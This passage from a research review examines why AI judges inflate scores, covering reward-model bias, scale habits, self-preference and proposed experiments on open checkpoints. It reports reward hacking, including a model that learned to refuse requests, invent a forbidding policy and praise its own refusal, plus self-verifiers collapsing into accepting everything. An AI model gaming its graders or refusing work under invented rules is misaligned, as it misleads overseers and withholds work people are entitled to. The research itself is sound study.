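The average score rose from 4.1 to 4.7 out of 5, so it can rise by at most another 0.3 points. The researchers report that the rising scores sped up saturation and made it harder for the judge to tell responses apart. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and write that its bias towards the first position hindered further improvement in the third.

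### Whose preference was it?

The experiment supports the third link in the chain from human comparisons to leniency: training on comparisons that favour high scores raises the scores. It provides little evidence for the first link, because no person compared the judgments. Meta had already trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preferences, which may have produced the initial 63% preference, but pretraining or the examples of judging could also have produced it. The researchers didn't test a base model as a meta-judge.

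They also didn't run a version without the meta-judge's preference for high scores. The meta-judge favoured long judgments too, and they countered that bias by discarding pairs in which the preferred judgment exceeded a length limit. A similar filter for scores would have shown how much of the rise in scores depended on the meta-judge's preference for high ones.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes other ways to choose the preferred judgment. One compares each judgment with a known correct answer, so a score loses whether it is too high or too low. Another chooses the most common score among several judgments. This does not inherently favor high scores, but it reinforces whatever score the model already gives most often and would probably make scores more concentrated.

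### Judges trained on verifiable labels

Several newer methods reward a judge for matching known labels. Whether this prevents inflation depends on what the labels contain.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama models as judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs, built so that one response was better. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the worse response had a wrong final answer. One version of the judge scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and receives a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. Scores of 3 and 5 receive the same reward as scores of 8 and 10, so the reward neither encourages nor corrects generous scoring.

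This reward discourages saturation because a judge that gave nearly everything a 10 would produce many ties, which don't count as correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of ties fell from 25.1% to 9.4% on one benchmark and from 26.9% to 8.0% on another. Whitehouse and colleagues show how the scores are distributed but don't compare their level with human ratings.

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with a squared-error reward for matching a stronger model's scores. This does fix the level of the judges' scores, but any leniency in the stronger model's scores would carry over to the trained judge.

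The mix of labels in the training data affects how strict a judge's verdicts are. Suppose a judge earns a reward for each correct verdict, and only 25% of the training items are valid. A judge that rejects everything is right 75% of the time. The best strategy is to accept an item only if the evidence is at least three times as likely for a valid item as for an invalid one. A judge that keeps this threshold will be too severe when most of the work is good. If 75% of the training items were valid, the same reasoning would make it too lenient. With equal numbers of valid and invalid items, a judge that always accepts or always rejects is right only half the time.

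*Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that reward hacking occurred when about 75% of a verifier's training examples were negative, and that sampling equal numbers of positive and negative examples solved it. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also balances its examples, so that the model relies on reasoning rather than on how often each label appears.

*CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and verify solutions without an answer key. Balanced sampling kept the verifier stable, while a comparison method without it came to reject nearly all solutions, including the correct ones.

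A verifiable reward can make a judge harsher. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts in order to reduce sycophancy. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. The paper also cites a study which found that rewarding a debugging model only for passing unit tests taught it to report bugs in correct code.

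### When the judge's own score is the reward

Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere found signs that a model became more lenient when it learned from its own verdicts on its responses. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model checks each response against a list of requirements, such as a word limit, and the reward is based on the share it marks as satisfied. A separate program can check these requirements exactly. Without safeguards, the model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

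A model trained against a fixed verifier can raise its reward only by changing its responses, but if the model is also the verifier, the same update can raise the reward by making the verifier more permissive. Dash and colleagues call the end point of this process "always-yes collapse". The fall in accuracy is indirect evidence for it, and a rising share of yes verdicts on a fixed set of responses would be more direct. When they instead used the starting model as a fixed verifier, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%, so the damage seems to come from letting the verifier change, not just from its initial quality.

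They then also trained the verifier on examples with known labels and penalized it for yes verdicts on responses that had failed at least one requirement. With these safeguards, along with more verdicts per item and examples from the current run, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. In one comparison, making the penalty five times as strong lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.6% to 74.8%, possibly because it suppressed correct yes verdicts. A fixed external verifier with 120 billion parameters did much better, reaching 85.0% after 500 steps.

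Scores can rise without the judge becoming more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned by DPO to prefer the ones it accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning.

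To find the cause, Zhou froze the original judge and had it assess wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did the reverse, changing the judge while keeping the source of the responses fixed. When a model scores its own latest work, a rising average alone doesn't show whether the answers changed, the judge changed, or both.

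Judges from other model families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, the share accepted rose from 44% to 55%. When a Gemma model was both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key, with the same algorithm and data, the judge's acceptance rate didn't drift away from the true accuracy. A judge without the key also worked if it had to solve the problem first. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a further training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and counted only exact matches as correct, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. An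 essay has no single answer to match, so this remedy doesn't transfer directly to ratings of open-ended work.

Liu and colleagues trained models on open-ended prompts, and most of the models eventually scored close to the maximum from their own judge. When that judge had no reasoning step, scores from a stronger judge eventually fell. Making the training judge larger only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. One model trained against a reasoning judge learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. The stronger judge gave such outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The model thus learned to inflate its assessment of its own work because a judge rewarded this, though the praise was only one part of the trick.

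Occasionally using a correct judge may not be enough when the usual judge's errors are systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) alternated between a faulty verifier and a correct one during training. Using the correct verifier once every 10 steps mostly repaired runs that would otherwise have stopped improving, but collapsing runs still collapsed, only a little more slowly.

Even a model trained on verifiable rewards can get undeserved scores from a judge that reads its work later. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examined two programming models, one trained with rewards from running its code and the other with rewards from an AI judge. Both produced many programs with invalid syntax while their judge-based scores stayed high. A syntax check, which takes little computation, would have exposed the problem.

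## Other explanations and what each predicts

In a few of the experiments described so far, researchers changed the reward and the model's scores changed with it. Most lenient judges come from developers who don't disclose their training in such detail, and several other processes could have inflated the judges' ratings.

If the reward favours high ratings, the judge should overrate weak and strong work by about the same amount, except near the top of the scale, where there is less room. This overrating should increase during preference training. When the question is instead how flawed the work is, a judge trained to praise will give too low a number, but one trained to give high numbers will give too high a number and so seem harsh.

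### Favourite numbers

A model may write some numbers more often than others whatever it is rating, perhaps because they were common in its pretraining text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* measures this habit directly. The researchers asked five open models for a random integer within the range of a rating scale, in ten different wordings, and averaged the probabilities that each model gave to each number. They then computed a correction for each number y:

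B(y) = log(equal share / average probability of y when the model picks at random)

When the model later rates something, the method adds λ × B(y) to the raw value (logit) from which the model computes the probability of y. Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 picks 5 with probability 40%, twice its equal share of 20%. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of a 5. If the model picks 2 with probability 10%, the correction doubles the weight of a 2.

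Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1. The correction helped Llama the most. When models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, it raised Llama's rank correlation with human scores from 0.07 to 0.47 and cut its root-mean-square error from 3.0 points to 1.5. The average correlation of the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

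The method failed on the fourth task, which was to rate the helpfulness of AI assistants' replies from 0 to 4. As mentioned earlier, most judges gave most replies a 3 on this task. The models had shown little preference for 3 when picking at random, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. The judges probably favored 3 because of something in the task itself. The rubric may have contributed, since it defines a 3 as a successful reply that "could be slightly more comprehensive", which is true of almost any reply.

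All five judges had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show that number habits come from pretraining. It also cites research in which instruction-tuned models in particular often failed to pick numbers evenly.

Changing the labels on a rating scale helps distinguish a habit of writing a particular number from a preference for high ratings. If the best mark becomes 1 or A, a habit of writing 5 can no longer inflate the ratings, but a preference for the best mark still can. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letter grades and with Roman numerals. With ordinary numbers, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5. The new labels changed about 20% of its scores on the largest set of responses but did not fundamentally alter their distribution. A habit of writing 5 therefore can't explain most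 of its top marks. Some of those marks may have been deserved, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 was lenient.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

A judge that avoids extreme scores is lenient towards weak work and severe on strong work. In the simplest version, it moves every score part of the way towards the middle of the scale, m:

s = m + b(q − m), with b below 1

Suppose a judge pulls scores toward the middle of a 0-to-10 scale, so that each score is only 0.7 times as far from 5 as it should be. Work that deserves a 2 then gets 2.9, and work that deserves a 9 gets 7.8. A reward for high ratings would instead raise the score of the work that deserves a 9, so the two explanations make different predictions for strong work.

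*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, chosen almost evenly from across the six human scores. Of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 that humans scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5.

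Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because scores can't go below 0 or above 5 and any error on a drawing at either end must move inwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model that they had trained on human scores. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the image model on 25.6%. GPT-5's slope was lower by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), so it squeezed the scores slightly more than the image model did.

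GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 4, more than it gave to the drawings that deserved a 5. I think this counts against the view that the model can use the top score but is reluctant to, although Zhang and colleagues take it as support. Even a reluctant judge would give more 5s to the better drawings if it could tell the two groups apart, so GPT-5 probably couldn't, or the human scores didn't reliably reflect a difference. Their argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1.

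The other models scored good drawings too low, and not only because they avoided the top score. Gemini gave a 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, and Claude to 69%. Both rarely gave a score above 3 to a drawing that deserved 3 or less.

Changing the prompt did not remove the pattern. When the researchers showed GPT-5 thirty scored drawings as examples, five for each score, it recognized 52% of the best drawings instead of 22%, but its accuracy on the worst rose only from 35% to 41%. They also removed all medical language, in case it made the model cautious, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

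Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that human annotators dislike extreme ratings and that RLHF passes this dislike on to the models. If they are right, preference training would lower the slope without making judges generous overall. This is an alternative to the explanation that RLHF rewards high ratings, but both treat RLHF as a cause.

Avoidance of extremes can't explain the leniency towards the merchant texts described earlier. Experts rated those texts highly, so a judge drawn towards the middle of the scale would have scored them lower than the experts did. This explanation fits the English learners' essays better, because the judges were most severe on the best ones. But they also underrated the weakest essays, which a judge avoiding extremes would have overrated.

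### Sharpening

Training can raise the average rating even if nothing in the reward favours high numbers. Suppose a model gives an essay a 6 with probability 0.3, a 7 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.4, for an average of 7.10. Sharpening, which makes likely responses still likelier, might have the same effect as squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The squares are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.34, and the new average is

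(6 × 0.09 + 7 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.16) / 0.34 = 7.21

The average moves towards the most likely score, which here is also the highest. If the model had started with a probability of 0.4 on the 6 and 0.3 on each of the others, squaring the probabilities would have lowered the average from 6.90 to 6.79.

A small reward for high numbers can produce the same average. The last column of this table uses the earlier training formula, with β = 1 and a reward of 0.155 per extra point.

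| Score | Before training | After sharpening | After a reward for high numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 26.5% | 25.1% |
| 7 | 30% | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| 8 | 40% | 47.1% | 45.6% |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.21 | 7.21 |

The individual probabilities distinguish the two causes, though the averages don't. Sharpening leaves the 6 and the 7 equally likely, because they started out equal, while the reward makes the 7 more likely. A strong enough reward also changes which score is most likely, which sharpening never does. Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature, so a researcher could test for sharpening by sampling the earlier model at lower temperatures. If one of those temperatures reproduces the later model's scores, sharpening is enough to explain the rise.

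These tests work best when the model writes only a score. If it writes a justification first, training sharpens the distribution over whole responses, which can change the most common score. Suppose a model has six possible justifications that end in a 6, each with probability 10%, and two that end in an 8, each with probability 20%. The 6 starts out more common, at 60%. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the 8 rises to 57% and the average score goes from 6.8 to 7.1, because the 8's probability was divided among fewer justifications.

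### Errors that the judge misses

A judge may begin with full marks and take some off for each fault it finds. If it finds only a share d of the faults, then on a scale from 0 to 10

s = 10 − d × (10 − q)

With d = 0.6, work that deserves a 4 gets 6.4, and work that deserves a 9 gets 9.4. The slope equals d, flawless work gets the right score, and the judge never scores work too low. When giving yes-or-no verdicts, such a judge accepts nearly all valid items and rejects only the invalid ones whose faults it notices. The judges of programming feedback showed this pattern.

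This explanation predicts that more able judges are less lenient. The closest evidence from recent judges comes from a study that measured position bias but not leniency. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two model families on 419 adversarial pairs of responses and recorded how often a verdict changed when the two responses swapped places. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. More accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight, but much of this could reflect other differences between the two families.

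A judge's ability depends on the task. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter judge was more accurate than its 1.7-billion-parameter judge on the adversarial pairs (67.8% against 46.3%), about as accurate on another set of comparisons, and less accurate on a set of technical answers (53.0% against 59.5%). A larger judge might therefore be just as lenient as a smaller one if it is no better at finding the relevant errors. Asking the same judge again hardly helps either. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only to 48.2%, because it usually repeated its mistakes.

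Leniency should also shrink when the judge can compare the work with a correct answer. Li and colleagues gave judges a reference answer worth full marks, which changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores and brought the judges' scores closer to human ones. They report the size of the changes but not whether scores rose or fell on average, so the result doesn't show whether the judges became stricter.

Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, described in the previous section, provides stronger evidence. With the same training, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, so most of its leniency there came from failing to check the answers.

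However, if training rewards high ratings, inflation should also be greater where errors are hard to see, so a reference answer could reduce leniency under either explanation. A better test would have the judge list the faults before giving a score. If it finds the same faults as human experts and still gives a higher score than they do, missed errors can't be the reason.

### A habit of agreeing

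People sometimes agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Psychologists detect this by including statements with opposite meanings. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied the same idea to 56 models. It computed each trait once from the ordinary statements and once from the reversed ones. If a habit adds b to every answer, it raises the first result by b and lowers the second by b, so the gap between them is 2b. The study attributes the models' apparent consistency mainly to such habits, not to stable traits. Leaving out reversed statements that contained a negation hardly changed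 the results on a 300-item personality test, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain the gaps. But the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether a model tends to agree or to disagree. Rating statements about oneself is also very different from scoring essays by strangers.

The same method would work for ratings. Suppose a judge rates quality from 0 to 10 and, in a separate conversation, rates how flawed the work is from 0 to 10. Subtracting the second number from 10 gives another estimate of quality. If g is the judge's generosity and b its habit of giving high answers, the two estimates are

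- from the question about quality: q + g + b
- from the question about flaws: q + g − b

A judge may score work too high because it is generous about quality or because it tends to give high numbers whatever the question. Asking it to rate both quality and flaws from 0 to 10 helps separate these explanations. Suppose the work deserves a 6 for quality and a 4 for flaws. A judge that is generous by one point would give 7 for quality and 3 for flaws, while a judge that adds one point to every rating would give 7 and 5. To estimate the two effects in general, subtract the flaw rating from 10 and compare the result with the quality rating. Half the difference between them is b, the number of points the judge adds to every rating. Their average is q + g, where q is the quality score the work deserves and g is the judge's generosity.

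The reversed question separates generosity from a habit of giving high answers, but not from missed errors, because a judge that overlooks faults will also give too low a number for flaws. The calculation also assumes that the two scales mirror each other. People might not treat a 6 for quality as equivalent to a 4 for flaws, so human raters would need to answer both questions too.

A judge that tends to answer yes accepts too much feedback when asked "Is this feedback valid?" and rejects too much when asked "Is this feedback invalid?" Asking both questions about the programming feedback would show whether the term "agreeableness bias" fits those judges.

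### Prompts and rubrics

The investigation by Li, Dou and colleagues began by accident while they were using a language model to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a response worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

In their experiments, listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the much smaller Qwen3 8B's on the largest set of responses. The changes may have partly cancelled out, but GPT-4o's average could have moved by as much as 0.29 points. That is about 7% of the range from 1 to 5, while the models' surplus on the merchant texts was about 5% of the range. Rubric order could therefore create or hide an offset as large as that surplus.

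A reference answer can shift a judge's scores towards the reference's own score. When Li and colleagues supplied a reference labelled with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give similar scores to the answers they rated. A judge shown a mediocre example could therefore seem harsh on good answers and lenient on bad ones without any change to the model.

If the prompt causes the leniency, changing the wording should make it appear or disappear in the same model, whereas a preference learned in training should persist through most rewordings. Judges might also give softer verdicts when the prompt includes the consequences of a verdict, such as a student failing a course or a developer retraining a model.

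### A judge's own work and its relatives'

A judge that favours its own writing will look lenient if much of what it rates is its own. Measuring this requires allowing for differences in quality and for the judge's general strictness. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did so with a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = judge's own constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

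The constant and β are the intercept and slope of the line used earlier to measure leniency. If β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the constant is 0, the judge scores another model's text of quality 0.5 at 0.40 and its own text of the same quality at 0.65.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers, and three trained people rated them too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than other models' answers of equal quality. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. An effect of that size can change a close ranking, but it is far too small to explain why a judge accepts most bad work.

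*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, the study described earlier, found a clearer contrast. Compared with human raters who didn't know who had written what, OpenAI's o1 overrated its own feedback for acknowledging what the student got right, finding a flaw and not giving away the answer. It underrated teaching assistants' feedback on the first of these. A general preference for high ratings would have raised both sets of scores.

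Judges may also favour models that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned base models on the answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "students" in pairs. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does has an average of 50%, so its leakage score is 20%.

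With students built on Mistral 7B, leakage was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score can't detect a preference that both judges share, so the near-zero result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair.

Teacher models, acting as judges, favoured students trained on their answers more than students trained on their preferences. Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% after SFT on the teachers' answers, 5.2% after DPO on the teachers' choices between responses, and slightly negative when the students only saw a few of the teachers' answers in the prompt. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' writing, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time, so the judges were probably responding to style. Rewriting the responses in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage between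 GPT and Gemini judges.

These are win rates, so they measure favouritism, not how high a judge's ratings are. If favouritism causes leniency, the offset should be positive for a judge's own and related work and near zero or negative for everything else. The merchant judges fit this only partly, because they also overrated one another's texts.

### Generous examples in supervised fine-tuning

The examples used in SFT may contain generous ratings. If the writers gave an average of 8 to work that deserved a 7, a model that imitates them well will be about one point too generous. This can happen even if no reward favours high ratings.

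If the model learns to give high scores by imitating examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the rise should appear during SFT. Training on examples with harsh ratings would then make the model score harshly, and removing the examples that contain ratings should remove most of the effect. If the reward model instead favors high ratings, scores should rise further during preference training, even when it starts from the same SFT checkpoint.

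The creativity judgments and sycophancy tests described earlier suggest indirectly that SFT plays a large role, but those studies didn't measure the level of ratings. Even if inflation first appears after SFT, preference training could still be a cause, because many SFT examples come from models that had already been through it.

### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other cause is involved. In the last column, the judge rates how flawed the work is, so a higher number means worse work. Several of these causes may combine, and two with opposite effects could leave an offset near zero.

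| Explanation | Offset | Slope | Training stage | Rating of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours praise | Positive | Near 1, lower near the top | Rises in preference training | Too low |
| Reward favours high numbers | Positive | Near 1, lower near the top | Rises in preference training | Too high |
| Favourite numbers | Depends on the model and the scale | Below 1 | Pretraining, or any later stage | Drawn to the same numbers |
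| Avoiding extremes | Positive for weak work, negative for strong | Below 1 | Unknown, possibly preference training | Too low for weak work, too high for strong |
| Sharpening | Moves towards the most likely score | Can rise or fall | Any stage that makes likely responses likelier | Moves towards the most likely answer |
| Missed errors | Positive for flawed work, zero for flawless | Below 1 | Shrinks at any stage that improves error detection | Too low |
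| Habit of agreeing | Positive if agreeing means approving | Near 1 | SFT or preference training | Too high |
| Prompt and rubric | Changes with the wording | Changes with the wording | None needed | Depends on the new wording |
| Favouring own or related work | Positive only for that work | Similar for own and other work | Any stage that shapes the judge's style | Too low only for that work |
| Generous SFT examples | Same as in the examples | Same as in the examples | Rises in SFT | Too low if the model learned generosity, too high if it learned high numbers |

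## Experiments that would isolate the reward model's part

Several of these causes have similar effects on a finished model, so comparing more judges with more human raters probably won't show whether the reward model is responsible. Researchers could learn more by testing a reward model directly, by following one model's ratings through its training, or by changing the reward and training again. Retraining costs the most, but only it can show that the reward causes the higher ratings.

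### Nine versions of a review

The simplest experiment uses works that experts agree deserve a 4, a 6 or an 8 out of 10. For each work, the researcher writes one neutral review and makes three copies that are identical except for a final rating of 4, 6 or 8. The reward model then scores every copy. One work at each level is enough to illustrate the design, but a real study would need many.

Rewards for reviews of different works aren't comparable, because reward models learn from responses to the same prompt. The table therefore gives each reward relative to the reward for the accurate rating of the same work. The values come from the earlier formula, a × s − c × (s − q)², with a = 0.5 and c = 0.25.

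| Deserved score | Review gives a 4 | Review gives a 6 | Review gives an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −6 | −2 | 0 |

For the work that deserves a 6, ratings of 4 and 8 are equally inaccurate, yet the 8 earns two points more. A preference for accuracy can't explain that gap. Two contrasts summarize the whole grid:

H = average over the three works of (reward for an 8 − reward for a 4) / 4

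A = (reward for an 8 − reward for a 4, if the work deserves an 8) − (the same difference, if the work deserves a 4)

H is the average increase in reward for each extra rating point, across good and bad work. A measures how much more a high rating is rewarded when the work deserves it. In the table, the reward for an 8 minus the reward for a 4 is −2, 2 and 6 for the three works, so H is 0.5 and A is 8. H would be 0 if the reward depended only on the rating's accuracy, and A would be 0 if it depended only on the rating given.

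The researcher can also use the two contrasts to predict how far training could inflate ratings. Under the formula, H equals a and A equals 32c, so the rating with the highest reward is 16 × H / A points above the deserved one, or one point in this example. A reward model might also favour the number 8 itself, so the researcher should repeat the test with ratings of 3, 5 and 7.

People could compare the same reviews. If 60% of them preferred the review that gave an 8 to the one that gave a 4, for work that deserves a 6, the log-odds of that choice would be 0.41, or about 0.1 per point. If a reward model trained on their choices had an H of 0.5, it would have greatly exaggerated their preference. Asking both strangers and the people who wrote the work would show whether people prefer high ratings mainly for their own work.

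### Praise without a higher number

A reward model may give higher rewards to warm wording, high ratings, or both. To separate these effects, researchers can write critical, neutral and warm versions of each review and pair each version with each of three ratings. Critical wording with an 8 and warm wording with a 4 will probably both earn low rewards because the wording doesn't match the rating. Averaging the rewards for each tone across ratings, and for each rating across tones, should roughly cancel the effect of these mismatches.

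A program can replace a number without changing anything else, but rewriting a review to sound warmer may also change its length or grammar. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE*. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. Comparing the originals with the rewrites therefore made the reward model appear to penalize opening vowels, when it was penalizing typos.

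Their solution is to rewrite each response twice. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the first rewrite removed the opening vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when the second restored it. Comparing the two rewrites therefore shows, correctly, that the vowel had no effect. To test the effect of praise, the researcher would rewrite a critical review as a warm one, rewrite that as a critical one, and compare the rewards for the two rewrites.

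Rewriting twice cancels changes that the rewriting model makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. It doesn't cancel changes that depend on the direction, such as added length if warm rewrites are always longer. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found larger effects of sentiment by rewriting twice than by comparing positive and negative texts. A simple comparison may therefore understate how much praise raises a reward model's score. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

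Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model's sensitivity to a feature isn't enough to predict how a language model trained against it will behave. An intermediate step that takes little compute is to use the reward model to select among judgments written by a language model. The SFT model could rate each work 16 times, and the researcher could compare the rating that receives the highest reward with the average of all 16 ratings.

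Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used this kind of selection to test four reward models on ordinary benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 responses improved average performance by 5.8 to 10.3 points, depending on the reward model. But after PPO training against the same reward models, the language models' averages differed by only 1.2 points. Selection can therefore show that a preference affects realistic judgments, but it doesn't reliably predict how much training will change them.

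### The same items at every checkpoint

To find out at which stage of training ratings rise, a researcher could have every checkpoint of one open pipeline rate the same few hundred works. The works should cover the whole scale and have several human ratings each. Recording the probability of each possible score, instead of asking for written answers, would make it possible to include the base model. The researcher would compare the offset, slope and correlation with human scores at each stage. Having the models also rate how flawed each work is would help separate leniency from a tendency to give high numbers.

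*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) provides a template, although it concerns a different behaviour. It tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think on the same 76 tasks, with the same instructions and scoring. Fourteen of the checkpoints came from the reinforcement learning stage, which would be enough to show whether ratings rise gradually or jump at one point.

Suitable checkpoints already exist. The following table draws on lists in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), *Coopshift* (2026) and *Tulu 3* (2024).

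| Model family | Released stages | Method of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | Base, SFT, preference-trained, final | DPO |
| OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B | Base, SFT, preference-trained, final | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (8B, 70B, 405B) | Base, SFT, preference-trained, final, and an 8B reward model | DPO |
| Zephyr 7B | Base, SFT, preference-trained | DPO |
| InternLM2 7B | Base, SFT, preference-trained | RLHF |
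| Nemotron-Cascade | Base, SFT, preference-trained | RLHF |

InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade matter most for isolating the reward model's part, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. OLMo 2's preference comparisons are also synthetic, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, so a rise in scores at its DPO stage would be weak evidence of what people prefer. The researcher should also check which checkpoint each model was trained from. *Coopshift* notes that the SFT version of SmolLM2, another open model, started from a different checkpoint than the published base model.

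Ratings may rise during preference training simply because the model receives more training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured the proportion of bias in OLMo 3 7B's behaviour at 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This proportion isn't a measure of leniency, but it kept rising in the reinforcement learning stage, which didn't depend on comparisons between responses.

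A researcher could train a control model by starting from the same SFT checkpoint and continuing SFT on the preferred responses from the comparisons, for as many steps as preference training took. Both models would learn from the preferred responses, but only the preference-trained model would also learn from the rejected ones. If the two models' ratings rose equally, learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses would have added nothing to the increase.

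A rise larger than the control's would still reflect the particular preference data used, not preference training in general. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two lines of models, Instruct and Think, that both go through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias towards harmless options jumped at the preference-tuning (DPO) stage in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model but stayed near its original level throughout the Think pipeline. The Instruct preference data ranked chat responses, while the Think data ranked the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoning model. If leniency comes from a preference for praise in conversation, it should also jump at the DPO stage in Instruct and change little in Think.

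Each stage also starts from what the model learned in earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compared five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Before the final stage, it mostly used balanced data so that the models would enter that stage without a strong preference. For ratings, the equivalent would be SFT examples with accurate marks, which should bring the offset close to zero before preference training begins.

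### Swapping the training data

A single pipeline can't show whether leniency depends on the base model, because all its checkpoints share the same one. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction datasets between models, a method they call cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer.

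Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. When the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, the average distance between groups was about 12% larger than the distance within them, compared with only about 4% when they grouped the models by instruction data. Both groupings were loose, with silhouette scores of 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instruction data, where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean overlapping groups.

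Some biases did appear only after fine-tuning. On one test of whether believable conclusions distort logical judgments, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on its original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most of the fine-tuned models kept the sign associated with their base model. A bias can therefore first appear during fine-tuning and still depend on pretraining.

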